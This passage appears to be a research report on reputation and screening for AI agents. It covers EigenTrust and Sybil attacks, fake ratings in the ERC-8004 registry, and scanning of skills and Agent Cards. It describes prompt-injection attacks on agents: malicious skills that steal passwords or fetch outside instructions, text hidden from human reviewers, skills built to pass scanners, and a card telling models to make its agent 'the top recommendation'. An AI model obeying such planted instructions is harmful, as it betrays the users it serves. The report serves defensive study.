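TRAVOS, a later model built on the beta score, judges witnesses by their accuracy instead. The client compares a witness's similar past opinions with how the client's own dealings then turned out. If the witness was often wrong, the client moves the witness's current report towards the neutral starting point. FIRE, a trust model from the same period, also checks witnesses' ratings against the client's own experience. These checks would expose an enticer after a few bad recommendations, but only to clients that had acted on them. An enticer could also avoid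 detection by reporting accurately on a hundred agents and lying about one.

Another precaution is to limit how often one witness's ratings count. *Decentralized Reputation Management for cooperating Software Agents in open Multi-Agent Systems* (Grünert, Hudert and colleagues, 2006) describes a system that uses only one rating for each pair of agents in each role. This stops two colluding agents from repeatedly raising each other's scores with invented jobs, but an attacker with ten identities can still rate the same agent ten times. Both parties must also sign a ticket for the transaction they are rating, though Grünert and colleagues concede that their system cannot verify that a signed transaction took place.

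### EigenTrust

Discounting a witness's reports according to its reputation is circular, because that reputation depends on reports from other witnesses, which must be discounted in the same way. EigenTrust handles this by calculating all the scores together. An agent's score is the trust that other agents place in it, weighted by their own scores.

The calculation starts with each agent's own experience. Agent *i* subtracts the number of bad dealings it has had with agent *j* from the number of good ones, and replaces any negative result with zero. It then divides this score by the sum of its scores for all agents, so that the results add up to 1. Without this division, a malicious agent could give its allies arbitrarily high scores. Replacing negative results with zero loses some information, because an agent with more bad dealings than good gets the same score as one that *i* has never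 met.

Kamvar and colleagues then find the scores that satisfy

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap.

Here *t* is the list of scores, and *C* is the table of who trusts whom (the raised T means the calculation adds up the trust each agent receives rather than gives). The list *p* identifies the agents that the designers trust in advance, and *a* is the weight they give to that choice. The calculation is like following a walker who moves from agent to agent, choosing each next step according to the current agent's trust. At each step, with probability *a*, the walker instead jumps back to a pre-trusted agent. An agent's score is the share of time the walker spends at that agent.

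In an example with four agents, A gives 0.9 of its trust to B and 0.1 to C, perhaps because C once helped it. B trusts only A, while C and D trust only each other.

When *a* = 0, the walker never jumps back. It can move from A to C, but no path leads from C or D to A or B. A walker that starts at A has about a 0.5% chance of still being at A or B after 100 steps, and in the long run all the trust ends up with C and D.

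If *a* is 0.2 and A is pre-trusted, B receives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of A's score. A receives 0.8 of B's score plus 0.2 from the pre-trust, so its score is 0.2/(1 − 0.8 × 0.72), or about 0.47. The other scores are calculated the same way.

| Agent | a = 0 | a = 0.2, A pre-trusted | a = 0.2, C pre-trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.34 | 0 |
| C | All trust, shared with D | 0.10 | 0.56 |
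| D | All trust, shared with C | 0.08 | 0.44 |

The method depends on someone choosing whom to pre-trust. If they choose C, as in the last column, the two honest agents end up with scores of zero. Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted members essential and warn that none of them must belong to a malicious group. They suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers, and leave other ways of choosing to later research. In an ecosystem shared by competing companies, it isn't obvious who would make that choice or why the others would accept it.

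The method can work well when the choice is sound. Kamvar and colleagues simulated a file-sharing network in which 40% of the members always supplied bad files and vouched for one another. Without reputation scores, about 87% of downloads were bad. EigenTrust reduced this to about 10%, and some of these came from honest members, who supplied a bad file by mistake 5% of the time. The researchers assumed that the scores were calculated correctly. In the proposed network, several members calculate each score and settle disagreements by majority vote, which a group controlling more than 40% of the network could influence.

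In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) simulated EigenTrust with and without pre-trusted members, against a colluding group in a network with one type of task. With honest pre-trusted members, attacks succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 14% when clients chose at random. Without pre-trusted members, attacks succeeded 23% of the time, so using the scores was worse than choosing at random.

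### Which rules can resist false identities

False identities can still raise an agent's score when A is pre-trusted. Suppose C invented D. Without D, C would have nobody to exchange trust with, so EigenTrust would send C's trust to the pre-trusted members, and C would score about 0.04 instead of 0.10.

In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005), Cheng and Friedman examined whether any rule can prevent such gains. Traupman summarises their main result as showing that every symmetric reputation system is in theory vulnerable to Sybil attacks. A rule is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of reports, so that swapping two agents' names only swaps their scores. An attacker can defeat any such rule by building a fake copy of the whole network, including every agent and every report. The most respected real agent then has a fake twin in the same position, and a symmetric rule must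 give both the same score. The undiscounted beta score is symmetric, and so is EigenTrust when it spreads the pre-trust evenly over all agents.

Cheng and Friedman also showed that certain asymmetric rules resist the attack. These rules measure reputation from a particular starting point that an attacker cannot copy, such as the client itself. One of them, maximum flow, treats each agent's trust in another as a pipe of a certain width. An agent's score is the amount of water that could flow to it from the client. In the four-agent example, all the flow from A to C has to pass through a pipe of width 0.1, so C scores 0.1 however many accomplices it invents, and no accomplice can score higher.

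This protects a client that is comparing two agents, but it doesn't limit the attacker's total gain. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) adds up the scores of all the attacker's identities and compares the sum with what the attacker earned through honest work. If C invents fifty accomplices, each can score 0.1 through the same low-capacity link, for a combined score of 5. Maximum flow therefore fails this stricter test, although it passes Cheng and Friedman's. The stricter test seems more relevant to a marketplace, because fifty fake translators with mediocre scores could each steal a contract.

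Keeping the sum of the scores fixed isn't enough either. EigenTrust's scores always add up to 1, and in the example C's group holds 0.19 of that total however many identities it contains. But Stannat and colleagues point out that personalised PageRank, which is closely related to EigenTrust, still lets an attacker obtain far more work from others than it contributes. The attacker needs only one false identity and very strong mutual trust between itself and that identity, as C and D have.

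*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) describes a way to limit an attacker's false votes to roughly the number of trust links between its identities and honest users. The attacker has to deceive more people to cast more votes, and creating more identities doesn't help. This works only if honest users form these links carefully. If an agent marks every partner as trusted after one successful job, an attacker can easily get links from it.

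Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) conjecture in *MeritRank* that a reputation system cannot be generalizable, free of trusted parties and resistant to Sybil attacks all at once. The conjecture is unproven, but it is consistent with the rules above. EigenTrust depends on parties trusted in advance for its resistance to Sybil attacks, and maximum flow gives a client no information about agents to which it has no chain of trust.

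### An excellent translator that steals money

So far each agent has had a single score, which assumes that it is equally honest and skilled in every kind of work. Suppose an agent has completed 90 translations, all of them good, and handled 10 supplier payments, in 6 of which it sent part of the money to itself. Its 94 good reports and 6 bad ones give it a beta score of 0.93, so a company looking for an agent to pay its suppliers would probably hire it.

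Separate scores for each type of task prevent a good record in one from hiding a bad record in another. An agent that translates well but steals some payments could score 0.99 for translation and 0.42 for payments. Weighting reports by value within a single score would help less. If each payment counted as much as twenty translations, the agent's combined score would be 0.59, which would make it look mediocre at translation without clearly showing that it steals.

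As early as 2006, Grünert and colleagues kept a separate record for each role. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) develops this idea for agents based on language models. Each agent has a "reputation card" for each type of work, and every entry also records the method used to check the result and the strength of that check. An automated scan counts for less than an expert's attempt to break the work. A policy engine then uses the relevant card to decide which agent gets a job, how much access it receives and how large a deposit it must make.

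One example compares two programming agents bidding to check the security of software that controls $10 million. Agent α has done 500 debugging jobs with 92% success, confirmed by automated tests. Agent β has done 50 debugging jobs with 88% success and 30 security reviews with 85% success, confirmed by experts. Across all jobs, the beta formula gives α 0.92 and β 0.86. For security alone, β scores 0.83, while α has no security reviews and stays at 0.5. Even ten security jobs confirmed only by automated scanners would not put α ahead under the proposed policy.

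Chishti and colleagues propose AgentReputation but report no experiments. They rank the checks by strength but don't specify how many automated scans equal one expert review, which a formula combining the two would need. They suggest choosing the people who check an agent's work at random, because a dishonest agent could collude with them.

Separate cards give no warning if the agent has never handled a payment, because its payment card is blank, like any honest newcomer's. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this case in a simulated network of 100 agents with five types of work. The malicious agents first did good work in code generation and praised one another there. They then moved to security reviews and did bad work, with help from accomplices and new identities. Clients used one of four methods to choose among eight candidates for each job.

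| Method of choosing | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| At random | 22% |
| One EigenTrust score for all work | 38% |
| A separate EigenTrust score for each type of work | 22% |
| MG-EigenTrust, the method Zhang and colleagues propose | 3% |

Using a single reputation score was worse than using none, because attackers who had earned a good score on other work kept it for the work where they cheated. Using a separate score for each kind of work removed that harm but did no better than chance.

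MG-EigenTrust keeps a separate score for each type of work and lets a limited amount of reputation pass between similar types. It also replaces the fixed list of pre-trusted members with initial trust calculated partly from each agent's deposit. Nobody has to choose the pre-trusted members, but a wealthy attacker can buy some of the initial trust. The system destroys or freezes an agent's deposit when it receives verified proof of fraud.

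Nearly all of the improvement came from the penalties. When Zhang and colleagues switched them off, attacks succeeded 33% of the time, again worse than choosing at random. Switching off either the adjustment for similarity between types of work or the check for agents that behave well in one type and badly in another made almost no difference. However, security review and code generation are closely related, so there was little for the similarity adjustment to correct in this experiment. It might matter more for less similar types of work, such as translation and payments.

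The penalties depend on proof of bad work, and in the main experiment all bad work left proof. When only a quarter of it did, 9% of attacks succeeded and the attackers still made a small profit. When half of it did, they lost money. It is reasonable to expect proof of a diverted payment, because the payment leaves a bank record, but not of the secret sale of a contract.

Even with complete evidence, the system had a false-positive rate of 55%, which on the usual definition means that it flagged more than half of the honest agents. It caught 95% of the attackers. Zhang and colleagues say the threshold needs adjusting and that serious penalties would require appeals and human oversight. The experiment used simulated participants rather than working language-model agents, and it took the fraud proofs as given.

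## The ERC-8004 registry as a test of open agent reputation

Researchers have tested most of the scoring rules above only on simulated agents. ERC-8004, the standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, provides evidence from real use. Since January 2026, anyone has been able to register an agent there, and almost anyone could rate it. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, so anyone can inspect the full history of registrations and ratings.

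### The three registries

The standard defines three registries, each a program that runs on the blockchain (a "smart contract").

Anyone who pays the transaction fee can add an agent to the Identity Registry and receives a numbered token for it. Whoever holds the token owns the agent and can sell it. The token can point to a registration file with the agent's name, description and service addresses, such as the address of its A2A Agent Card. Only the owner, or an operator the owner appoints, can change this pointer, and the owner may leave it empty.

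The Reputation Registry accepts feedback from any account except those of the agent's owner and operators. Each record identifies the agent and the reviewer and contains a number, with up to two tags describing what the number measures. The number can be negative and as large as 10³⁸. Reviewers may also link to a file with details, such as proof of payment or the identifier of an A2A task, but the registry neither requires nor checks these details. A reviewer can withdraw a record, which marks it as withdrawn but does not delete it, and anyone can attach a reply.

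The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. The agent's owner or operator sends a request to a particular validator, and only that validator can answer, with a value from 0 to 100. The validator might rerun the job with its own money at stake, or examine cryptographic evidence of which software ran. Since the agent's side chooses the validator, a client would still need a reason to trust the validator. The registry was not in use on the main networks during the period covered by the available data.

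Earlier versions of the standard were stricter about ratings. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed that when an agent accepted a client's task, it should authorise that client to rate it. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The current version drops both restrictions. An agent can therefore no longer block a critic by withholding authorisation, but those who have never dealt with it can now rate it too.

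### What people registered

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) covers every ERC-8004 registration and feedback record on Ethereum and two compatible blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from launch to 13 May 2026. The records include 173,473 agents and about 155,300 pieces of feedback.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
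| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
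| Median cost of filing one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 12,000 of the agents, or 7%, had a valid registration file that could be retrieved and listed a service. The study did not test whether these services worked, although its summary calls them live, so the true share of working agents is probably lower. ASPERN's *rating changes*, a data company's running count, reports that 279 of 2,088 agent hosts responded successfully when the company contacted them on 30 November 2026.

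Many registrations are placeholders or copies. More than half of the agents on Ethereum have no registration file at all, and 49,187 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain, share the same one-line description of a trading agent. But mass registration isn't necessarily deceptive. One account associated with the Nookplot platform held 6,975 new agents and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses, as a service that registers agents for its customers would.

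### Numbers that cannot be averaged

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for a client to rely on the average of an agent's ratings, and found that the registry met none of them. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, no one must be able to move the average at will with a few false ratings, each rating must come from a real interaction, and manipulating the score must cost more than it gains.

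It fails the first because the number in a feedback record can mean almost anything. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* lists a response time of 560 milliseconds and revenue of $560, and both go into the registry as 560. An agent with one quality rating of 90 and this response time would average 325, and a slower response would raise the average.

A client can ask for the average under a single tag, but reviewers use the same tag in different ways. On Ethereum, the 19 records tagged "review" had a median of 4, yet a quarter of them were 86 or higher. Some reviewers were evidently scoring out of five and others out of a hundred, so a 4 could be a good mark or a terrible one.

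### How far false ratings can move a score

Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, and an attacker wants to change the mean to *τ* with one more rating, *x*. The new mean is (*nm* + *x*)/(*n* + 1). Setting this equal to *τ* gives

x = (n + 1)τ − nm.

If an agent has ten honest ratings with a mean of 90, an attacker can lower the mean to 50 with a single rating of −350, because (900 − 350)/11 = 50. A longer record offers no protection, because the attacker can submit a more negative rating. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 records with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its mean to zero.

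Statisticians measure this weakness by the breakdown point, the smallest share of false data that can move a result as far as an attacker likes. When ratings are unbounded, one false value is always enough to do this to the mean, so its breakdown point approaches zero as honest ratings accumulate. The median, the middle value once the ratings are in order, has a breakdown point of one half. If the ten ratings run from 86 to 94 and the middle two are both 90, adding a rating of −350 leaves the median at 90.

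Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent the one-record attack on agents with long histories. Raising the mean of *n* honest ratings from *m* to *τ* would then take *k* = *n*(*τ* − *m*)/(100 − *τ*) false ratings of 100. For example, raising the mean of ten honest ratings from 80 to 90 would take ten false ones. The table shows the effect when the honest ratings are 76, 77, 78, 79, 80, 80, 81, 82, 83 and 84.

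| False ratings of 100 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 81.8 | 80 |
| 5 | 86.7 | 82 |
| 9 | 89.5 | 84 |
| 10 | 90 | 92 |
| 11 | 90.5 | 100 |

The median resists false ratings better until they equal the honest ones in number, and then it fails completely. That would be good protection if each reviewer were a separate person, but when one party can open any number of accounts, the main obstacle to outnumbering the honest reviewers is the fees. At the median price on Base, 1,552 ratings would cost only about $4.20, plus the cost of setting up the accounts.

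Most agents are far easier targets because they have so few ratings. If an agent has a single rating of 80, one false rating of 100 raises both its mean and its median to 90. Xiong and colleagues used a score of 90 as the threshold for a trusted agent and found that one extra record was enough for the median agent to reach it, even with ratings capped at 100.

### Reviews without a visible customer

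At least 98.7% of the records on each blockchain had neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task. The reviewers could still have been real customers who left these out, so Xiong and colleagues also looked at payments. Many agents charge through x402, a protocol for small automatic payments in a digital currency tied to the dollar. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never made an x402-type payment to anyone, and these reviewers wrote 94.9% of the feedback.

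This doesn't prove that the feedback is invented. Some customers may have paid in other ways or used free services, and many records only report whether a server can be reached, which anyone can test without buying anything. But a client reading the registry can't tell these reviews from invented ones.

The cost comparison is less convincing. On Base, agents with at least one traceable payment had received a median of $0.70, which is 259 times the cost of filing a record. Money already received is a rough guide to what an attacker could gain, and the figure leaves out payments made through an intermediary. The $0.70 may matter more than the ratio, because a market with so little to steal gives little idea of how hard people would attack a registry used to choose agents for confidential contracts.

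### Are the flagged reviewers really one party?

Every account needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, so somebody has to send a new account its first coins. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first coins back from account to account. They grouped reviewers whose coins came from the same source, even across different blockchains, because a person who opens fifty accounts will probably fund them all from the same place.

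Independent users can also share a funding source. Many people get their first coins from an exchange, which may pay thousands of customers from a few of its own accounts. The test excludes smart contracts as funders because they are often shared infrastructure, but it includes ordinary accounts, which an exchange can also use to pay customers. The paper doesn't discuss exchanges or estimate how many reviewers the test flags wrongly.

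It instead offers evidence of how some of the groups behaved. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, roughly three-quarters of all feedback there, and gave a score of 70 in 73% of them. Unrelated customers of an exchange would not do that. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts made no further transactions. The main test would have missed this group because it excludes smart contracts, so it produces false negatives as well as false positives.

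The case is weaker on Ethereum. The study's totals imply that flagged reviewers there wrote about three records each and the others about eleven. Somebody using disposable accounts might produce that pattern, but ordinary people who bought their coins from the same exchange and left a review or two would too. I put much more weight on the results for the other two blockchains than on Ethereum's 73.5%.

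The payment proofs raise a similar doubt. On Base, 770 records included one, and 713 of these came from flagged reviewers. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the proofs are no sign of honesty, since anyone can type one in. But 669 of the 770 cited a payment that appears on the blockchain. Only 57 of the 770 came from unflagged reviewers, so flagged reviewers wrote at least 612 of those 669. They may have copied the reference from someone else's payment, paid themselves, or been genuine customers.

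A party that controls many accounts isn't always dishonest. A company might test agents automatically from dozens of accounts and report the results truthfully. A client should still count the company's reports as one opinion.

### The designers' answer

ERC-8004 never offered the raw average as a trust score. An earlier draft warned of Sybil attacks and left complex scoring to services built around the registry, which would assess the reviewers. Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, the guide to an adapted copy of the contracts, explains that the built-in summary function works only if the client supplies a list of reviewers. A stranger's −350 therefore has no effect on a client that lists only reviewers it trusts.

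This is a good answer to the attack on the average. Xiong and colleagues accept that the design was deliberate, but reply that the services meant to assess reviewers have yet to emerge. The purchasing agent from the earlier example has never encountered the translation agent, and probably hasn't encountered its reviewers either. Somebody has to draw up the purchasing agent's list of trusted reviewers, which is EigenTrust's problem of choosing whom to trust in advance.

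Quicknode's (2026) public viewer for the registry counts only values from 0 to 100 under tags that look like scores. This removes the −350 and the revenue figures, but not ten false ratings of 100. *AgentValve* (2026) limits a group of false identities to the trust that honest agents have extended to it, much as the maximum-flow rule does. Such methods need a network of agents that trust one another, but *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* finds that agents rarely rate other agents and that the feedback network is sparse.

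Filtering also can't create genuine reviews. If the Sybil test is roughly right, removing every Sybil review would leave most rated agents on Base and BNB Smart Chain with no reviews.

### Changing the standard

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the contract enforce a fixed unit and range for each tag, with one standard tag for an overall rating. The contract would then compute a median, or a mean without the most extreme values, and limit each reviewer's influence. (One reviewer on Base filed 1,181 records about the same agent.) They also want a default Sybil filter, with caps on groups that share a funder. Each rating would carry a cost that rises with its influence, such as a stake the reviewer loses after a successful dispute. A separate check would hide agents that are only placeholders.

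Their most important proposal is to tie each review to a verified interaction, such as a completed payment. This would work better against smears than against self-praise. To file ten complaints about a translator, a rival would have to buy ten translations, and the translator would receive the money. But a translator could get ten good reviews by paying itself from ten accounts, losing only the fees. If a marketplace takes 5% of each payment, a fake €60 job costs the translator €3. Weighting reviews by the amount paid wouldn't help much, because the translator can reuse the same money for each fake job.

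The contract would also have to identify which agent was paid. Of the 669 traceable payments on Base, 668 went into one marketplace's shared holding account, which later pays providers at addresses that don't match the ones in the registry. A rule that accepted only direct payments to an agent's registered address would reject nearly all of these payments. It would also exclude customers of free services.

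None of these changes appears to have entered the standard yet. *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that two related drafts were added in October 2026, but they cover group decisions and agent discovery, not ratings. The Validation Registry is still under revision and could run into the first problem again. In the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, a validation service operator points out that a validator's opinion on whether an action is wise and a validator's rerun of a calculation are both recorded as a number from 0 to 100. The operator suggests labelling each result with the kind of check that produced it.

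The registry has since grown. At the end of November 2026, ASPERN counted 2.36 million registrations across a larger set of blockchains. It had also read 911,582 ratings, 34% of which came from ten addresses. Of the 236,802 agents with any rating, 92% had a single reviewer, and for those agents the median rating is no safer to use than the mean.

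## Behavioural analysis before and after an agent is admitted

Most rated agents in the ERC-8004 registry have a single reviewer, so a client often has to judge a stranger without useful reports. Behavioural analysis means inferring what an agent is like from what it does, such as which files it opens, which addresses it contacts and what it returns for a test job. By contrast, an agent's code shows only what it could do, its Agent Card shows only what its provider claims, and its reputation depends on what others report. Security teams read an agent's files before they run anything, and many tools combine this reading with behavioural analysis.

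How much the company can examine depends on how it gets its translations. If it installs a skill, it can read the files, run them and log the results. If it sends contracts to a remote agent, it can examine only the Agent Card, the replies and its own record of the exchange.

### Scanning a skill without running it

A static scanner examines a skill's files without running them. The simplest scanners compare the files with signatures of known malware. Others search for suspicious patterns, such as a command that downloads and starts a program, or trace whether data could flow from a password file to a network connection. A skill also contains instructions in plain English, and harmful ones have no malware signature, so newer scanners use a language model to judge whether the instructions and code are harmful.

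The malware-scanning service VirusTotal uses a model in this way to summarise what a skill does, regardless of its description. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (February 2026) reported hundreds of malicious skills for OpenClaw, a popular personal agent. Some stole passwords and others gave an attacker remote access to the user's computer. OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, then began scanning skills with VirusTotal's help.

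Scanners of this kind can stop careless attackers, but a determined one can get past them. In *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits reports that it used four harmful test skills to bypass ClawHub's scanners, a scanner from Cisco and the three scanners used by another marketplace, skills.sh. The company says three of the four skills took less than an hour to devise and build. An attacker can keep testing a skill against a public scanner and revising it until it passes, so a scanner's detection rate on old attacks is weak evidence of how well it will stop such an attacker.

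Legitimate skills can also look malicious. Anthropic's own skills for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files include a script that loads extra code into another program, as some malware does. The script's stated purpose is to get round a restriction in the environments where the skills may run. One of the Cisco scanner's pattern rules rated this a medium risk, while its language model rated it low because of the explanation in the file. A scanner will flag many legitimate skills if it disregards such explanations, but relying on them will cause it to miss some malicious skills, because attackers can write plausible explanations too.

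Finding that a skill does things its description doesn't mention is more useful for showing a human reviewer where to look than for identifying malicious skills. Unit 42 built a tool that compares a skill's declared abilities with those it finds in the files and gives the file and line for each mismatch. The tool found at least one mismatch in 80% of the 49,943 skills on the OpenClaw registry. Even if every malicious skill had a mismatch, finding one would raise the probability of malice by only a quarter, for example from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 800.

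### Trial runs

Running a program can reveal behaviour that someone reading its code would miss. VirusTotal runs submitted files in several sandboxes and records which program started which. Its *Process trees in Livehunt* (2026) explains why this order matters, using ordinary Windows malware rather than agent skills. PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, is common in harmless activity, but it is far more suspicious when mshta, a Windows component that attackers often misuse, started it.

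Rules like this need testing on harmless files as well as malicious ones. VirusTotal's analysts drafted a rule about which program should start a certain Windows security process. It wrongly matched 19 of 43 clean files because the sandboxes recorded something unexpected, so the analysts dropped it. Another rule looked for programs that tamper with saved browser passwords. When the analysts made it check the whole chain of programs that led to the tampering, not only the last one, it caught five more of 420 malicious files and matched none of 324 clean ones.

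A result of zero in 324 is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.9%.

What a trial can detect also depends on which jobs the company gives the agent. The company could send the translation agent contracts for which it already has correct translations, then compare the two. If the agent altered one contract in a hundred at random, the company would have only an 18% chance of catching it with 20 test contracts, and would need about 300 for a 95% chance. An agent that cheats only on valuable contracts might pass any number of tests with low-value ones. No trial can reveal secret copying on the provider's servers.

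### Checking Agent Cards

A client can usually inspect only a remote agent's card before sending it work. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) presents a card checker called SecCard and tests it on real cards. A search of 36.1 million internet domains found 310 valid cards.

Two people independently labelled each card as benign, suspicious or malicious, using only its text. They agreed on 300 of the 310 cards and settled the rest by discussion. The final labels were 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card mixed ordinary marketing with an instruction for models to make its agent, Einstein, "the top recommendation" for certain requests.

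SecCard first checks that the card has all the fields A2A requires. Fixed rules then add points for warning signs, such as look-alike characters, odd web addresses, unsupported performance claims and skills that don't fit the agent's stated purpose. A card is rated suspicious at three points and malicious at eight. A language model also reads the card and rates it separately. This model has no tools or memory, which limits the harm it can do if an instruction in the card takes it over. On the Einstein card, the fixed rules gave a rating of only "suspicious", while the language models detected the attempt to influence the choice of agent.

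Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested nine models as judges and counted both suspicious and malicious cards as untrusted. The table shows the results for four of them on the 310 real cards.

| Model | Untrusted cards caught (of 28) | Benign cards wrongly flagged (of 282) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 73 | 27% |
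| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 | 18% |

The model that caught every untrusted card also flagged nearly half of the benign ones. A purchasing agent that relied on it would reject a large share of honest sellers.

The researchers also took 60 benign cards and made ten altered versions of each, one for every type of attack they had identified, including planted instructions, exaggerated claims, misleading skills and attempts to influence the checker. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals (1.7%). The 5.0% measured on the 282 real benign cards is a better guide to its false-alarm rate because it comes from a larger sample.

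Results varied even more on 260 cards that another language model had written from scratch. The best judge caught 92.3% and the worst, a small model that anyone can run locally, caught 25.8%. Exaggerated claims were among the harder attacks to recognise, perhaps because honest providers exaggerate too. GPT-5.5 caught 86% of them, while two of the small models caught only 17%.

All these figures concern the card's contents, not the provider's behaviour. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues name monitoring after the first contact as the next step.

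### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose a registry lists 100,000 agents, of which 100 are malicious. A detector that catches 95% of malicious agents and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones will flag 95 malicious agents and 999 honest ones. Only about 9% of its 1,094 alarms will be correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of agents that are malicious, *d* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of honest agents that it wrongly flags, then

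share of alarms that are right = pd/[pd + (1 − p)f].

When malicious agents are rare, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would increase the share of correct alarms only from 8.7% to 9.1%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095%.

The answer depends heavily on how common malicious agents are, and estimates for skills differ. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), a report by the security company Snyk, reports confirmed malicious content in 76 of 3,984 skills (1.9%). The security company ESET examined about 900,000 skills and flagged more than 3,000 (0.3%) as malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns*. ESET's count needs some caution, because a detector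 that wrongly flagged one honest skill in 300 would produce 3,000 flags from 900,000 honest skills.

The table applies the formula to these shares. The last column uses GPT-5.5's results on real Agent Cards, which may not carry over to skills but give a rough idea of how a realistic detector might perform.

| Share that is malicious or untrusted | Alarms that are right: 95% caught, 1% false alarms | Alarms that are right: 89% caught, 5% false alarms |
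|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 2% |
| 1 in 300 (ESET's skills) | 24% | 6% |
| 1.9% (Snyk's skills) | 65% | 26% |
| 9% (untrusted cards among the 310) | 90% | 64% |

*Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) reports an extreme example from a small firm, which ran NVIDIA's open-source scanner on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files, with the scanner's optional language model switched off. The scan produced 276 findings of high or critical severity. The firm read every one and found nothing malicious. Seven findings pointed to real but known weaknesses, and the other 269 were false alarms, some of them from skills that quoted a typical prompt injection to warn the agent against it. The scanner could still detect attacks, since it blocked nine of ten harmful skills that the firm planted as a test.

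Screening can still be worthwhile when most alarms are wrong. In the example with 100,000 agents, only 5 of the 98,906 that pass are malicious, so the risk of choosing a malicious agent falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. If the purchasing agent can choose among many translators, it loses little by skipping the flagged ones. However, more than ten honest providers lose business for each malicious agent stopped. A marketplace would need much stronger evidence than one alarm to justify expelling a provider or taking its stake.

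A second detector can supply some of that evidence. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes independent mistakes, about 90% of the agents flagged by both are malicious. But detectors' mistakes are often related. Two scanners could easily flag the same harmless skill because it quotes a prompt injection, and the second alarm would then add almost no evidence. A trial run or a human reviewer would add more than another scanner of the same type.

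### When the approved version is not what runs

In June 2026, the security firm AIR published a harmless test skill that offered to build a web page. Hoppe (2026) later examined the file in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* and found no malicious code. The skill's instructions sent the agent to an outside web page for setup, as legitimate skills often do, but AIR controlled that page and could rewrite it after a scanner had approved the skill.

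Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, passed the skill. AIR advertised it on Instagram and, by its own count, reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The skill collected only users' email addresses. AIR sells security products, so it had an interest in reporting a large number, but even a much smaller one would show that the method works outside the laboratory.

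Criminals had already used a similar approach. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, many of the harmful OpenClaw skills found in early 2026 contained instructions for the agent to download and run files from elsewhere, rather than malicious code of their own.

The skill's own files can change as well. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described findings by the security company Zenity about skills on skills.sh. Attackers had copied existing skills and only later added code that steals login details. One family of these copies had 1.7 million downloads, which made the copies look popular. Some users may have downloaded a copy while it was still harmless and never updated it, so the figure is not a count of victims.

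A reviewer and an agent sometimes read different text, even on the same day. VirusTotal analysed 35,878 submitted skills, and its *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) reports that some malicious ones hide part of their instructions from human reviewers.

In all these cases, the agent acted on something other than what the reviewer had approved. The usual advice is to pin versions, which means recording the exact version that passed the check and refusing any other, but this helps only in some cases.

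| Case | What differed from the checked version | Effect of pinning |
|---|---|---|
| Zenity's copied skills | The publisher added harmful code later | Blocks the change until the company approves an update |
| AIR's test skill | An outside page could change while the skill stayed the same | None |
| Hidden instructions | The agent read text that the reviewer had missed | None, because the approved version is already harmful |
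| Remote translation agent | The provider changed the software behind the same card | None |

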